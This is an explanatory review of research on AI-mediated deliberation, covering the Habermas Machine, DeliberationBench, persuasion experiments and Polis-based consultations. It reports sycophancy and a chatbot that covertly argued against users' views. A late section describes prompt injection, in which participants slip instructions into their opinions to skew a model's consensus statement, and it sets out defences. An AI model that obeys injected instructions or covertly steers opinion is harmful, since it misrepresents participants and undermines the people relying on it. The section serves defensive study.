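Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less coloured by the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or was polarising. The article's one-page summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, but this is true only if fairness means that the writer's own opinion doesn't show.

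A fair objection is that the human mediators were amateurs. *habermas machine*, an online explainer of the study, calls them untrained, although the article describes their training. Professional mediators could have asked people what they meant and tried out proposals on them. Neither the human mediators nor the machine had a critique round in this experiment, so the result compares only first drafts. It can't show whether the machine's revised statements would beat those of a person who had read the same critiques.

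Tessler and colleagues reply that superhuman mediation is not the main point. The machine writes a statement in seconds, whereas the human mediators needed several minutes, and nobody could read a thousand opinions in that time. A system that only matched a motivated amateur would still be useful to an organiser who can't afford a mediator for every table.

### What the critiques and the simulated election add

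The three main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, who held 1,047 discussions. In the final choice, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time.

Participants might simply have valued a text more after putting effort into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment in which all 245 participants wrote critiques. The machine generated some of the new statements with the critiques and others without them. Participants gave higher rankings to the statements that used their critiques, even after a correction for length.

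The main experiments also tested versions of the machine with parts removed. The simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement, according to the 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues. In the 2022 system, by contrast, training the drafting model raised agreement more than three times as much as selecting the best of 16 drafts did. The two systems differ in several ways, so the cause of this reversal is unclear. Still, it makes the general advantage of adding an election to a language model less certain.

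All these experiments took place in 2023 with a model from 2022. Tessler and colleagues also tried a newer model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, in place of the reward model. With a prompt but no further training, it predicted people's rankings better than chance but clearly worse than the reward model, which has only 1.4 billion parameters. This is probably because the reward model was trained on thousands of real rankings of this kind of text.

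The test doesn't settle how well a current general-purpose model would mediate. Gemini 1.5 Pro is several generations old, and it had to predict rankings, not write statements. It also had to make those predictions from only a short opinion from each person. GPT-4o did well at a similar task in Fish and colleagues' abortion study, where it had much more information about each person.

### Whether groups became less divided

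Before and after a session, participants rated how far they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between its two sides:

$$\text{group agreement} = \left|\,\%\text{ who agree} - \%\text{ who disagree}\,\right|$$

A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20, a 4–1 group scores 60 and a unanimous one scores 100. In the three main experiments, the average score rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 percentage points. One person joining the majority raises a group's score by 40 points, so an average gain of 8 amounts to roughly one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

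Participants also reported modest change, saying that their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of discussions and had not changed in 60%. Yet in two thirds of discussions, they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of their current view.

To test whether reading other people's opinions would have the same effect without a mediator, Tessler and colleagues had another 372 people rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. Agreement in these groups did not change (−0.5 points), and the difference from the mediated groups was statistically significant.

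This control group had no critique round, so its members did less work and had less time to reconsider. The extra round is probably not the whole explanation, however. The groups with human mediators had no critiques either, yet in an exploratory analysis their opinions converged to a similar degree in the rounds that the human mediator won. This suggests that a good joint statement can bring people closer together, whether a person or a machine writes it.

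### Majorities and minorities

A statement can win broad support by flattering the larger side. To see whether the machine did this, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns texts into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and placed every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They then estimated how much weight *w* the statements gave to the minority's opinions. In simplified form:

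$$\text{statement's position} = w \times \text{minority's position} + (1 - w) \times \text{majority's position}$$

On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and its weight rose from 0.29 in the first statements to 0.36 in those revised after the critiques. This moved the statements from 0.42 to 0.28 on a line with the majority's opinions at +1 and the minority's at −1. A likely explanation is that the first draft leans towards the majority, so the minority has more to criticise and the revision addresses some of its complaints.

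This evidence is indirect. Positions on the line account for only about 41% of the variation in people's own ratings of where they stood. They also show how close a statement is to each side but not whether it gives the minority's reasons, so a statement halfway between two camps might contain the best arguments of both or of neither.

Although the revised statements gave minorities extra weight, opinions moved more towards majorities. In discussions that began with some disagreement, the majority grew in 29–32% and the minority in 20–26%. Random changes of opinion would produce the opposite pattern, because the larger side has more members to lose. Groups that had seen more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to move towards the majority, so the statements' lean doesn't seem to be the cause. Perhaps the majority's arguments were better on average, or perhaps people gave way once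 they realised they were outnumbered. Theorists of deliberation would welcome the first explanation and worry about the second, but the experiments do not distinguish between them.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from a crowdsourcing website. For a more realistic test, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits members for citizens' assemblies, to select 200 people who matched the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. These participants used the machine in groups, in three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. All the groups discussed the same nine questions.

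The main results held up. Participants endorsed the statements about as strongly as in the other experiments, and agreement within groups rose again. Because every group had the same questions, the researchers could also see whether the assembly as a whole changed its mind:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
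| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net-zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two shifts and marginal for the other three. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings could be due to chance.

Four of the five shifts were towards positions that British voters would associate with the left. Given what questionnaires have found about the default opinions of language models, the machine may have pushed people that way. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way. The relation was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is somewhat reassuring, but the check would miss a statement that took a middle position while giving one side the better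 arguments. The assembly also had no control group, so part of the shift may have come from spending an hour thinking about the questions.

The sessions left out much of what an assembly normally does, including hearing from experts and finding facts. The machine can't keep a discussion on topic or check facts, so its statement may be ill-informed if people's opinions are.

### Participants who never met

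Participants in these groups never spoke to one another. Each wrote to the machine and read its replies, as if a mediator were going between people in separate rooms. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that this should not count as deliberation. In Sætra's view, people learn what others value by facing their disagreement and emotion, so they lose that benefit when a process removes the friction. Sætra also points out that the experiments did not measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another.

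Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the design reduces citizens to producing and rating opinions. They did not choose the topics, since a language model wrote the questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández suspects that Google also benefits from showing its technology in a socially useful role. This possible benefit is a reason to examine the results closely, which outsiders can do because Tessler and colleagues preregistered their main analyses and published their data.

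The separation also has advantages. Nobody can dominate the conversation or perform for the others, and people may admit to views they would hide in a meeting. In surveys after the sessions, participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never reported unwanted pressure. They also often said they had learned about other viewpoints.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) concede that purely digital methods may struggle to build trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that a policy can fail in practice if the people who agreed to it do not trust one another. They consider it an open question how much these things affect the quality of a proposal. The procedure arguably meets the minimal definition of deliberation, since participants weigh reasons and may revise their views. But they receive the other side's reasons only in the machine's wording, so they depend on it to report those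 reasons faithfully.

Using AI does not require this isolation. The 2026 paper cites Gelauff and colleagues' study of Stanford's online platform, where people talk to each other and software moderates. Participants rated these discussions about as highly as ones with human moderators on several points, including whether the group had considered opposing arguments.

### Trust in an impartial machine

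Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. In a May 2025 letter in *Science*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that this may have affected the results. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises their argument: people may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, without understanding how much its output depended on its designers' choices. Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?* quotes the letter's main examples: a different voting rule can produce a different collective choice from the same opinions, and changing the model's parameters would change which statements count as most representative.

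In the voting-age election, for example, someone who sees only the winning text cannot tell that the designers' choice of rule is why it beat X and Z.

Several results are hard to explain by trust in machines, because they compare one machine-written text with another. People preferred statements that took account of their critiques to statements that ignored them, and in 2022 they agreed less with statements that left out their opinions. The machine's apparent objectivity would have helped both kinds of text equally, though it could still have raised endorsement of all the statements and might have made people readier to change their minds. Sætra proposes testing whether people judge the same text differently when they think it comes from a machine. If endorsement fell when participants believed a neighbour had written the statement, part of the machine's success would be due to its reputation.

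Tessler and colleagues answer the point about voting rules by arguing that an explicit rule is an advantage. An organiser can inspect it, explain it to participants and replace it, for example with one that protects minorities more. None of this is possible with a chatbot that is just given everyone's opinions and asked for a summary. The null result from 2022 also suggests that the rule may matter less in practice than in constructed examples, at least for a small group's average satisfaction. But the answer covers only the voting rule, which counts predicted votes, and participants can't inspect how the reward model produces them.

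### Endorsing a text and reasoning together

Maurice Flechtner, who ran the simulations with groups of language models, objects that a high ranking shows only that people like a statement, not that they reasoned well together in reaching it.

The obvious danger is vagueness, because a system that maximises endorsement is rewarded for phrases like "responsible development". In the speed-limit example, the third person might accept the statement because it mentions pollution, or because they don't notice that it rejects lower limits.

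The experiments contain some evidence against this. Outside judges found the machine's statements more informative than those of human mediators, which would be unlikely if the statements were empty. Participants also changed their ratings of the original question, and the wording of the group statement had no bearing on that question.

Still, people can converge on a conclusion without sharing an understanding of the reasons for it. If a well-written statement changed people's positions but not their views of the reasons, the group agreement score could rise while the Deliberative Reason Index fell. The experiments recorded positions and endorsements but not how people weighed the considerations, so they can't show whether participants also came to share an understanding of the reasons.

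Researchers could find out by repeating the experiment and calculating the Deliberative Reason Index before and after. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that consistency between reasons and conclusions is one aspect of good deliberation, and said they had deliberately left the substance of people's opinions out of the original design. They did not insist that agreement be the goal. A statement could describe where the group agrees and where it disagrees, which would set the agenda for a vote. Such a statement would come close to a meta-consensus, but the system would need training on something other than endorsement to produce it reliably.

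### From five people to a thousand

The main promise of AI mediation is scale, but the experiments used groups of no more than five people. A current model can process a thousand opinions at once. However, the 2026 paper warns that maximising endorsement in such a large group might produce short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check whether a statement was based on opinions the model had made up.

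Tessler and colleagues propose working with groups of groups instead. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each table. It would then treat each set of ten statements as the opinions of a new group, write ten more statements, and finally combine those into one. Residents could inspect all 111 statements and see where their table's view had changed or disappeared.

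The final statement might not match what the thousand residents would endorse directly. If every stage simply followed its majority, a position could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 216 people out of 1,000. Random seating makes this very unlikely, but a minority of 30% would then be outnumbered at nearly every table, and its views might be lost in the first round. The Habermas Machine does not simply follow majorities, and the extra weight it gives minorities after critiques would help. But that extra weight was observed in groups where each person could criticise the draft. At the higher levels, somebody would have to do this on behalf of a whole table, and the proposal does not specify who.

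The 2026 paper also warns that the reward model may mispredict the preferences of people who express themselves less clearly or write in non-standard English, and that people over 65 were underrepresented in its training data. It adds that nothing in the system ensures that the 16 drafts cover the range of views in the group. If no draft expresses a minority's position, that position can't win, even if the model predicts every vote correctly. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions about them so that they can correct mistakes before the election.

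These results depend on people writing what they think. The participants had no reason to do otherwise, because the outcome had no consequences. In a real decision about a road or a school, someone who was happy with the first draft might still attack it after noticing that critics get more weight in the revision. Rankings limit the benefit of exaggeration in an ordinary election, but here the written opinions also shape the drafts and the predicted votes. Tessler and colleagues do not know how often people would try this or how well it would work, and they call for adversarial tests before anyone relies on the system.

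## Experiments on preparation, persuasion and tampering in deliberation

The Habermas Machine is used after people have formed their opinions, but a model can also affect a deliberation earlier, for example when a member of a citizens' assembly asks a chatbot about the topic the evening before. A participant can also try to manipulate a model that writes up the result. Only some of the experiments on these effects involve people talking to one another, and most of the rest study one person and a chatbot.

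### Seven minutes of preparation

Political theorists disagree about how much private reflection contributes to deliberation. Goodin and Niemeyer studied citizens' juries and found that jurors' attitudes changed more while they gathered information and reflected than during the formal discussions. Psychologists object that people who think alone mostly collect reasons for what they already believe. A chatbot that asks questions might challenge those reasons, and *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on real groups.

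They assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three policies: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), live facial recognition by the police, and an end to federal funding for public broadcasters. Everyone read a short neutral briefing and then spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

- Some talked to a chatbot that ran on Gemma 4, an open Google model. Its instructions were to help people state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and consider how an opponent might reason. It had to keep its replies to two or three sentences and could not praise, criticise or try to change anyone's position.
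- Some answered much the same questions in writing, alone.
- The rest watched an unrelated video.

In each of 391 groups, three people who had prepared in the same way then discussed the policy in a text chat for ten minutes, without any AI.

### The Discourse Quality Index

Li and colleagues scored the chats with the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003. It draws on Habermas's idea that participants should justify their claims and take other people's seriously. The version in this trial scores each relevant message on seven dimensions. Here are two invented messages from a discussion of the voting age. The short one is "I'm against it." The long one is "You're right that 16-year-olds pay tax, but many would vote as their parents do, which just gives parents extra votes. Could we start with local elections?"

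| Dimension | Range | Short message | Long message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to other participants | 0–1 | 0 | 1 |
| Links its demand to reasons | 0–3 | 0 | 2 |
| Appeals to the common good rather than one group's interest | 0–2 | 1 | 1 |
| Respects the groups that the policy affects | 0–2 | 1 | 1 |
| Respects other people's proposals | 0–2 | 1 | 1 |
| Acknowledges or values counterarguments | 0–3 | 0 | 3 |
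| Looks for common ground | 0–2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 3 | 11 |

A group's score is the average over its relevant messages. Groups that had prepared with the chatbot scored 0.23 points higher than the video groups (0.31 standard deviations) and 0.19 points higher than the groups that had written alone (0.27 standard deviations). The groups that had written alone did not differ detectably from the video groups. About 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if the chatbot had no effect. Seven minutes with the chatbot therefore produced a modest gain, spread in small amounts across the seven dimensions, none of which differed significantly from the video groups by itself.

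The gain appeared in groups whose members disagreed at the start (0.38 standard deviations over the video) but not in groups whose members were all on one side (0.04). This makes sense, because people who agree have few counterarguments to acknowledge. But only 88 groups were one-sided, and the estimate for them is too imprecise to show that the two kinds of group differ.

Gemma 4 both coached some participants and scored the messages, so it may have given higher scores to people who picked up its way of putting things. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of a second Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the two sets of scores closely matched on which groups did well. They also had people score a sample of messages. On the 89 messages that both the people and Gemma counted as relevant, total scores correlated at 0.70, but scores for respect for groups correlated at only 0.05, partly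 because nearly every message gets the same score on that measure. The overall ranking of messages is therefore more trustworthy than some of the component scores.

### What changed besides the scores

Before the discussion, people who had talked to the chatbot reported slightly more empathy with opponents, and a slightly better understanding of their reasons, than people who had written alone. Most of these differences faded once everyone had talked to real opponents. People who wrote alone became less sure that they understood how the policy would work, which is arguably healthy, but their positions became a little more extreme than those of people who had watched the video.

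Li and colleagues also checked whether the chatbot had steered its users. During the seven minutes, 30% of the chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of the writers and 17% of the video group. But by the end of the discussion, the average total change was about the same in all three conditions, and opinions had moved in the same direction. The chatbot seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have caused anyway.

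High discourse scores can be misleading, since the simulated citizens argued politely without listening to one another. The people in this trial did respond to the discussion. The gap between a group's two most distant members narrowed by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale in groups that had prepared with the chatbot, and by 0.37 in groups that had watched the video. However, Li and colleagues did not calculate the Deliberative Reason Index, so it is unclear whether participants' conclusions also came to fit their reasons better. Every member of a group had also prepared in the same way, while in a real assembly some would skip the exercise.

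### Rewording messages and what followed

Three years earlier, Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics*, tried to help people during a conversation. Participants discussed gun regulation in an online chat, and GPT-3 suggested ways to rephrase messages before they were sent. The sender could accept a suggestion or keep the original. Argyle and colleagues then asked participants whether they had felt understood and respected, and whether they would respect their opponents' views in politics more generally. The researchers concluded that such an assistant can improve these conversations.

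Some later research focused on helping people think rather than helping them word their messages. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yeo and colleagues in which prompts to reflect improved people's individual online comments, and Li and colleagues' own trial extends this to live discussion. Other research examined persuasion. Argyle and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue with Americans about immigration and schools, using several strategies. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), a simple, generally persuasive argument worked about as well as one tailored to the recipient. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears manipulation based on personal data, but it also means that a persuader can be about as effective without that data.

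### DeliberationBench: a standard for good influence

People change their minds when they learn something, so a model that changes minds isn't necessarily doing harm. Hewitt and colleagues needed a way to tell good influence from bad that people of all parties could accept. Their benchmark, DeliberationBench, uses Deliberative Polls, a format James Fishkin developed at Stanford. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issue in small groups, question competing experts and retake the survey. If talking to a model moves opinion in the same direction as a Deliberative Poll, Hewitt and colleagues take that as initial evidence that the model's influence is benign.

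The study used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, which had 2,460 participants in total and covered 65 proposals on taxes, benefits, voting, climate policy and the behaviour of chatbots. Then 4,088 other Americans rated some of the same proposals from 0 to 10 before and after talking to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters of this second group discussed the proposals with the model, while the rest talked about travel. The researchers did not instruct the models to persuade anyone.

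Across proposals, the average changes after these conversations were positively associated with the changes in the polls, both for American policy (p = 0.02) and for questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). There was no such association for the travel conversations, so the effect came from discussing the topic. The six models influenced people in much the same way, although participants found some more accurate or enjoyable than others.

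In the polls on American policy, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points, but after the conversations with models it was practically unchanged (+0.03), and individual opinions had become slightly more spread out. Hewitt and colleagues suspect sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but did not test this. A model's instructions may also matter. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), another experiment with one person and a chatbot, polarisation fell when the chatbot represented either a member of the user's own party who disagreed with the user or an opponent who agreed, roles that an ordinary assistant takes on only if told to.

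### Why the standard is debatable

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. Experts have to choose the briefing materials for a Deliberative Poll, and no choice is completely neutral. The polls' idea of desirable influence comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model might sometimes do better than a poll, for instance by providing a fact that the briefing omitted. Disagreement with the poll would then count against the model unfairly.

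The correlation is also a weaker test than it sounds, because it stays the same if a model adds an equal amount to every change in support. Suppose deliberation changed average support for three proposals by +1.0, 0 and −0.5 points, and a model changed it by +2.0, +1.0 and +0.5. The correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the model raised support for a proposal that deliberation had made less popular.

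A deeper problem is that Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural, yet it records only where opinions ended up. Citizens in a Deliberative Poll hear from people the decision will affect and can question experts who disagree. Someone who reaches the same view after ten minutes with a chatbot has done neither. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt concede that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They therefore advise against training models to match the polls, and treat a negative or missing association as a warning sign. Used this way, the benchmark is valuable because it could expose a model that pulls opinion away from what informed citizens tend to conclude, though a good score is much weaker evidence that a model influences people well.

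### How persuasive a model can be

The models in DeliberationBench had no instructions to change anyone's mind. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured what happens when they do. In three experiments with 4,055 people, a participant rated a political position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with either a model or a human persuader, and rated the position again. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people, compared with a neutral chat:

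| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had weeks of notice, paid research time, a say in the topics and cash bonuses. Coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by about 4 points. In a fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

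The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

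Organisers can remove part of a model's advantage by limiting it to short, slow replies, like those of the chatbot in Li and colleagues' trial. However, a slow model used to persuade people is still as good at it as a champion debater.

The effects also fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect among the people who returned had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found that 36–42% of a model's effect remained after one month. A decision at the end of an assembly would come before most of the effect had faded.

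### Persuasion outside the laboratory

These experiments paid people to listen to a political argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Other participants had an unmodified chatbot and then a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into a political argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world.

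This conclusion is convincing for everyday chatbot use, but it carries over poorly to organised deliberation, because an assembly that gives its members an AI adviser arranges the long, attentive conversation about one issue that people otherwise avoid. It is uncertain whether an adviser with no instruction to persuade would push people towards its own leanings. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models told to argue for a side moved people towards it, while ordinary informational conversations had no detectable effect. DeliberationBench found shifts after ordinary conversations, but did not test whether they followed the models' own political leanings. Together, these results suggest that an adviser's instructions matter more than its default opinions, so organisers should publish the instructions.

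### Why skewed values matter more in a persuasive model

A model's narrow default values matter mainly if people take its advice, because the model then changes the opinions that a deliberation is supposed to collect.

Scale makes this worse. Suppose an assembly has 100 tables, and each human facilitator shifts opinion at their table by about 5 points, some to the left and some to the right. If their leanings are independent, the shifts mostly cancel out, and the assembly moves by only about half a point. But if the same model advises every table and shifts each by 5 points in the same direction, the assembly moves by 5 points. Using models from several companies might not help much, since the six tested in DeliberationBench had such similar effects.

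Real participants can reject a group statement that misrepresents them, but this protects them only as long as their opinions are their own. A model that first advised people and later drafted their statement could persuade them to sincerely endorse a text that few would have accepted at the start. Separating the two jobs would reduce this risk, as would surveying people before they talk to the model. Warnings may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief lesson gave people some protection, though this was again tested in one-on-one conversations with a chatbot.

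### Tampering with a consensus statement

Participants may also try to influence the model. A language model receives both its instructions and the participants' opinions as text, and it does not always distinguish between them. Someone can therefore submit a contribution that the model may treat as an instruction, a technique called prompt injection. The aim might be to amplify one view, suppress another or redirect the whole statement. Prompt injection differs from exaggerating one's opinion, which people can also do with a human mediator.

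Gudiño-Rosero tested how well models resist tampering when they write consensus statements. The tests simulated attacks using opinions from a 2023 deliberative experiment in the United Kingdom and involved no live group. Models in their default state were widely vulnerable, most of all when opinion was evenly split, probably because a little manipulation could then change which side appeared to be in the majority. Statements on the most contested questions, where fairness matters most, would therefore be the easiest to manipulate.

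Gudiño-Rosero's defence uses a detector to look for suspicious contributions, converts opinions into a structured form before the model uses them, and trains the model further with reinforcement learning to make it more resistant. Together, these measures substantially reduced the number of failures but did not eliminate them. A detector can also flag honest but unusually worded contributions, so an organiser would need to let people appeal.

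The simulations do not include scrutiny by the participants, who would probably notice some attacks in a group of five but few in a public consultation with thousands of comments.

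## Public consultations that have used language models

Several public bodies have tried language models on consultations that bring in thousands of comments. Many of these trials build on Polis, an online platform that people have used since 2012 to look for agreement in large groups, originally without any language model.

### How Polis finds agreement

An organiser asks an open question, and participants answer with short statements. They vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements but can't reply to them, which makes it harder to start a quarrel.

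Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis compresses this table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together. K-means clustering then divides the map into opinion groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The calculation uses only the votes, not the wording of the statements.

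The software then looks for group-informed consensus, meaning statements that find support in every opinion group, whatever the groups' sizes. Suppose 100 people discuss the voting age and fall into groups of 80 and 20:

| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the voting age at 18 | 78 of 80 agree | 2 of 20 agree | 80% |
| Teach every pupil how elections work | 60 of 80 agree | 15 of 20 agree | 75% |

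Keeping the age at 18 has more supporters overall, but nearly all of them are in the larger group. A simple way to account for the groups is to multiply their rates of agreement. This gives 0.975 × 0.10, or about 0.10, for keeping the age at 18, and 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, for teaching pupils about elections. The statement about teaching scores much higher, but it leaves the voting age undecided, and critics question whether such agreement amounts to consensus.

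In Taiwan's consultation on Uber, nearly all participants wanted better taxis, but their agreement didn't settle what to do about Uber. Pressian's *조롱만 하는 SNS?* reports that about 900 people cast more than 30,000 votes on Polis in 2015, and 95% agreed that the government should use the dispute to improve the taxi industry. Uber, taxi companies and three ministries then discussed the points of agreement at a live-streamed meeting, and the transport ministry promised to change its rules. But the conflict continued. A 2016 law increased the fines for Uber drivers, and the company withdrew from Taiwan before returning in partnership with car-rental firms.

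### Adding language models to Polis

Polis finds opinion groups without a language model, but people still have to check incoming statements and explain the results. A written report takes dozens of hours of expert work. Small, Vendrov and colleagues, a team that included Polis's developers, tested whether Anthropic's model Claude could help in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023). They used data from a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which 2,000 of the city's 65,000 residents took part.

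Claude sorted the statements into topics that matched the team's own analysis, and the team considered sorting the least risky use of the model. Claude's summaries were broadly right but sometimes unclear. For example, Claude wrote that one group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", without explaining which side of the issue the group was on.

The riskiest use that Small and colleagues examined was predicting votes. In a large consultation, most people vote on fewer than 100 statements out of thousands, so over 90% of the table of votes may be empty. Given a person's earlier votes, an untuned model predicted the others with nearly perfect calibration. For example, when it gave agreement an 80% chance, people agreed about 80% of the time. Small and colleagues warn that predictions can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about people with unusual combinations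 of views. They reject any use of predicted votes to replace participants, and write that replacing whole groups with simulations would be "catastrophic".

They also feared that models would invent details, let political bias affect what they emphasise, or influence the opinions a consultation is supposed to collect. As safeguards, they proposed that people review every summary, that summaries cite specific comments, and that each group get to correct the description of its views. A model could also check how well a draft represents each comment and point a human editor to the worst omissions.

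One experiment has since come close to what they warned against. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for absent users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views and joins discussions on its own. It submits an opinion and ranks possible group statements, and the Schulze method uses the agents' rankings to choose the winning statement. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to misrepresent them.

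Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than opinions based on an interview about the topic, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649 on a scale where 1 means practically the same meaning. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions. The comparison with interviews is rough because only 33 opinions came from them, and users who give interviews may differ from the rest. Still, the results suggest that an agent can have a lot of information about its user and write much the same opinion as other users' agents.

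### Waves in Camden

Real consultations are harder to interpret than experiments because organisers seldom run a second consultation without the AI for comparison, participants often select themselves, and most accounts come from the organisers or their suppliers. They can still show whether the tools worked outside a laboratory and what public authorities did with the results.

Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) is unusually useful because it describes what went wrong. The London borough was the first to try Waves, a consultation method from the think tank Demos that alternates between many residents and a small panel. The council asked residents what would matter most to them if they or someone they loved needed care and support. The delivery budget was £31,500, excluding staff.

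| Phase | Residents | What they did | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | Over 1,200 | Submitted 2,235 priorities | Remesh |
| November–December 2025 | 41 | Heard experts, ranked ten themes and proposed 71 actions | Zoom, PSi, KnowMore |
| January–February 2026 | Over 550 | Commented on the results so far | Remesh |
| February–March 2026 | 30 of the 41 | Agreed on what to expect from residents, care workers, the council and central government | Zoom |

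Few of the AI features proved useful. Remesh, a survey platform, predicts how people would vote on statements they haven't seen, much as in the Polis experiment. The council decided not to use these predictions from the first phase because the supplier had not resolved the council's technical queries. PSi provides audio rooms where small groups discuss and vote without a facilitator. Staff had to check its automated analysis by hand, and participants found it harder to use than Zoom. Hardly anyone used KnowMore, a language model that answered questions from a fixed set of trusted documents. Some panel members said they had no time for it, and others did not find it useful.

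Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) reports that the project team analysed the residents' contributions. The consultation's successes are therefore better evidence about outreach, expert speakers and trained facilitators than about language models.

The panel also tried discussions with and without a human facilitator. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, an organiser reports that some groups without a facilitator sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Across the sessions, 83–93% of participants felt they had opportunities to share their ideas, but one complained that two others "hardly said a word". Demos considers the question of facilitation open.

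The expectations on the final list won between 83% and 97% support, well above the 73% threshold the panel had chosen for consensus. Some, such as "Act Respectfully & With Kindness", would be hard to oppose. Others, such as fair and sustainable funding, leave open who should pay.

In the consultation's first phase, 59% of participants had never taken part in a council decision before, but 67% were women and only 29% were men. The Sortition Foundation drew the panel at random from nearly 800 participants who had expressed interest in doing more. This made the panel broadly representative of the borough's demographics, but it couldn't include people who had ignored the first invitation.

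On 6 July 2026 Camden Council's cabinet resolved to note the findings, promote them nationally and suggest a debate in the full council, according to opengovernment.network's *We Care* (2026). The findings will also inform a new care strategy, due for approval in 2027. Most of the panel's 71 ideas were things the council already did, and the council took this as a sign that it needed to communicate better. It still prefers in-person or hybrid consultations to fully digital ones.

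### A 25-year plan for Bowling Green

Language models played a larger part in Bowling Green, which held another Polis consultation from 14 February to 17 March 2025. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* reports that anyone who lived, worked or spent time in surrounding Warren County could propose and vote on ideas for the next 25 years. Sensemaker, a Gemini-based tool from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, then sorted the responses and wrote them up.

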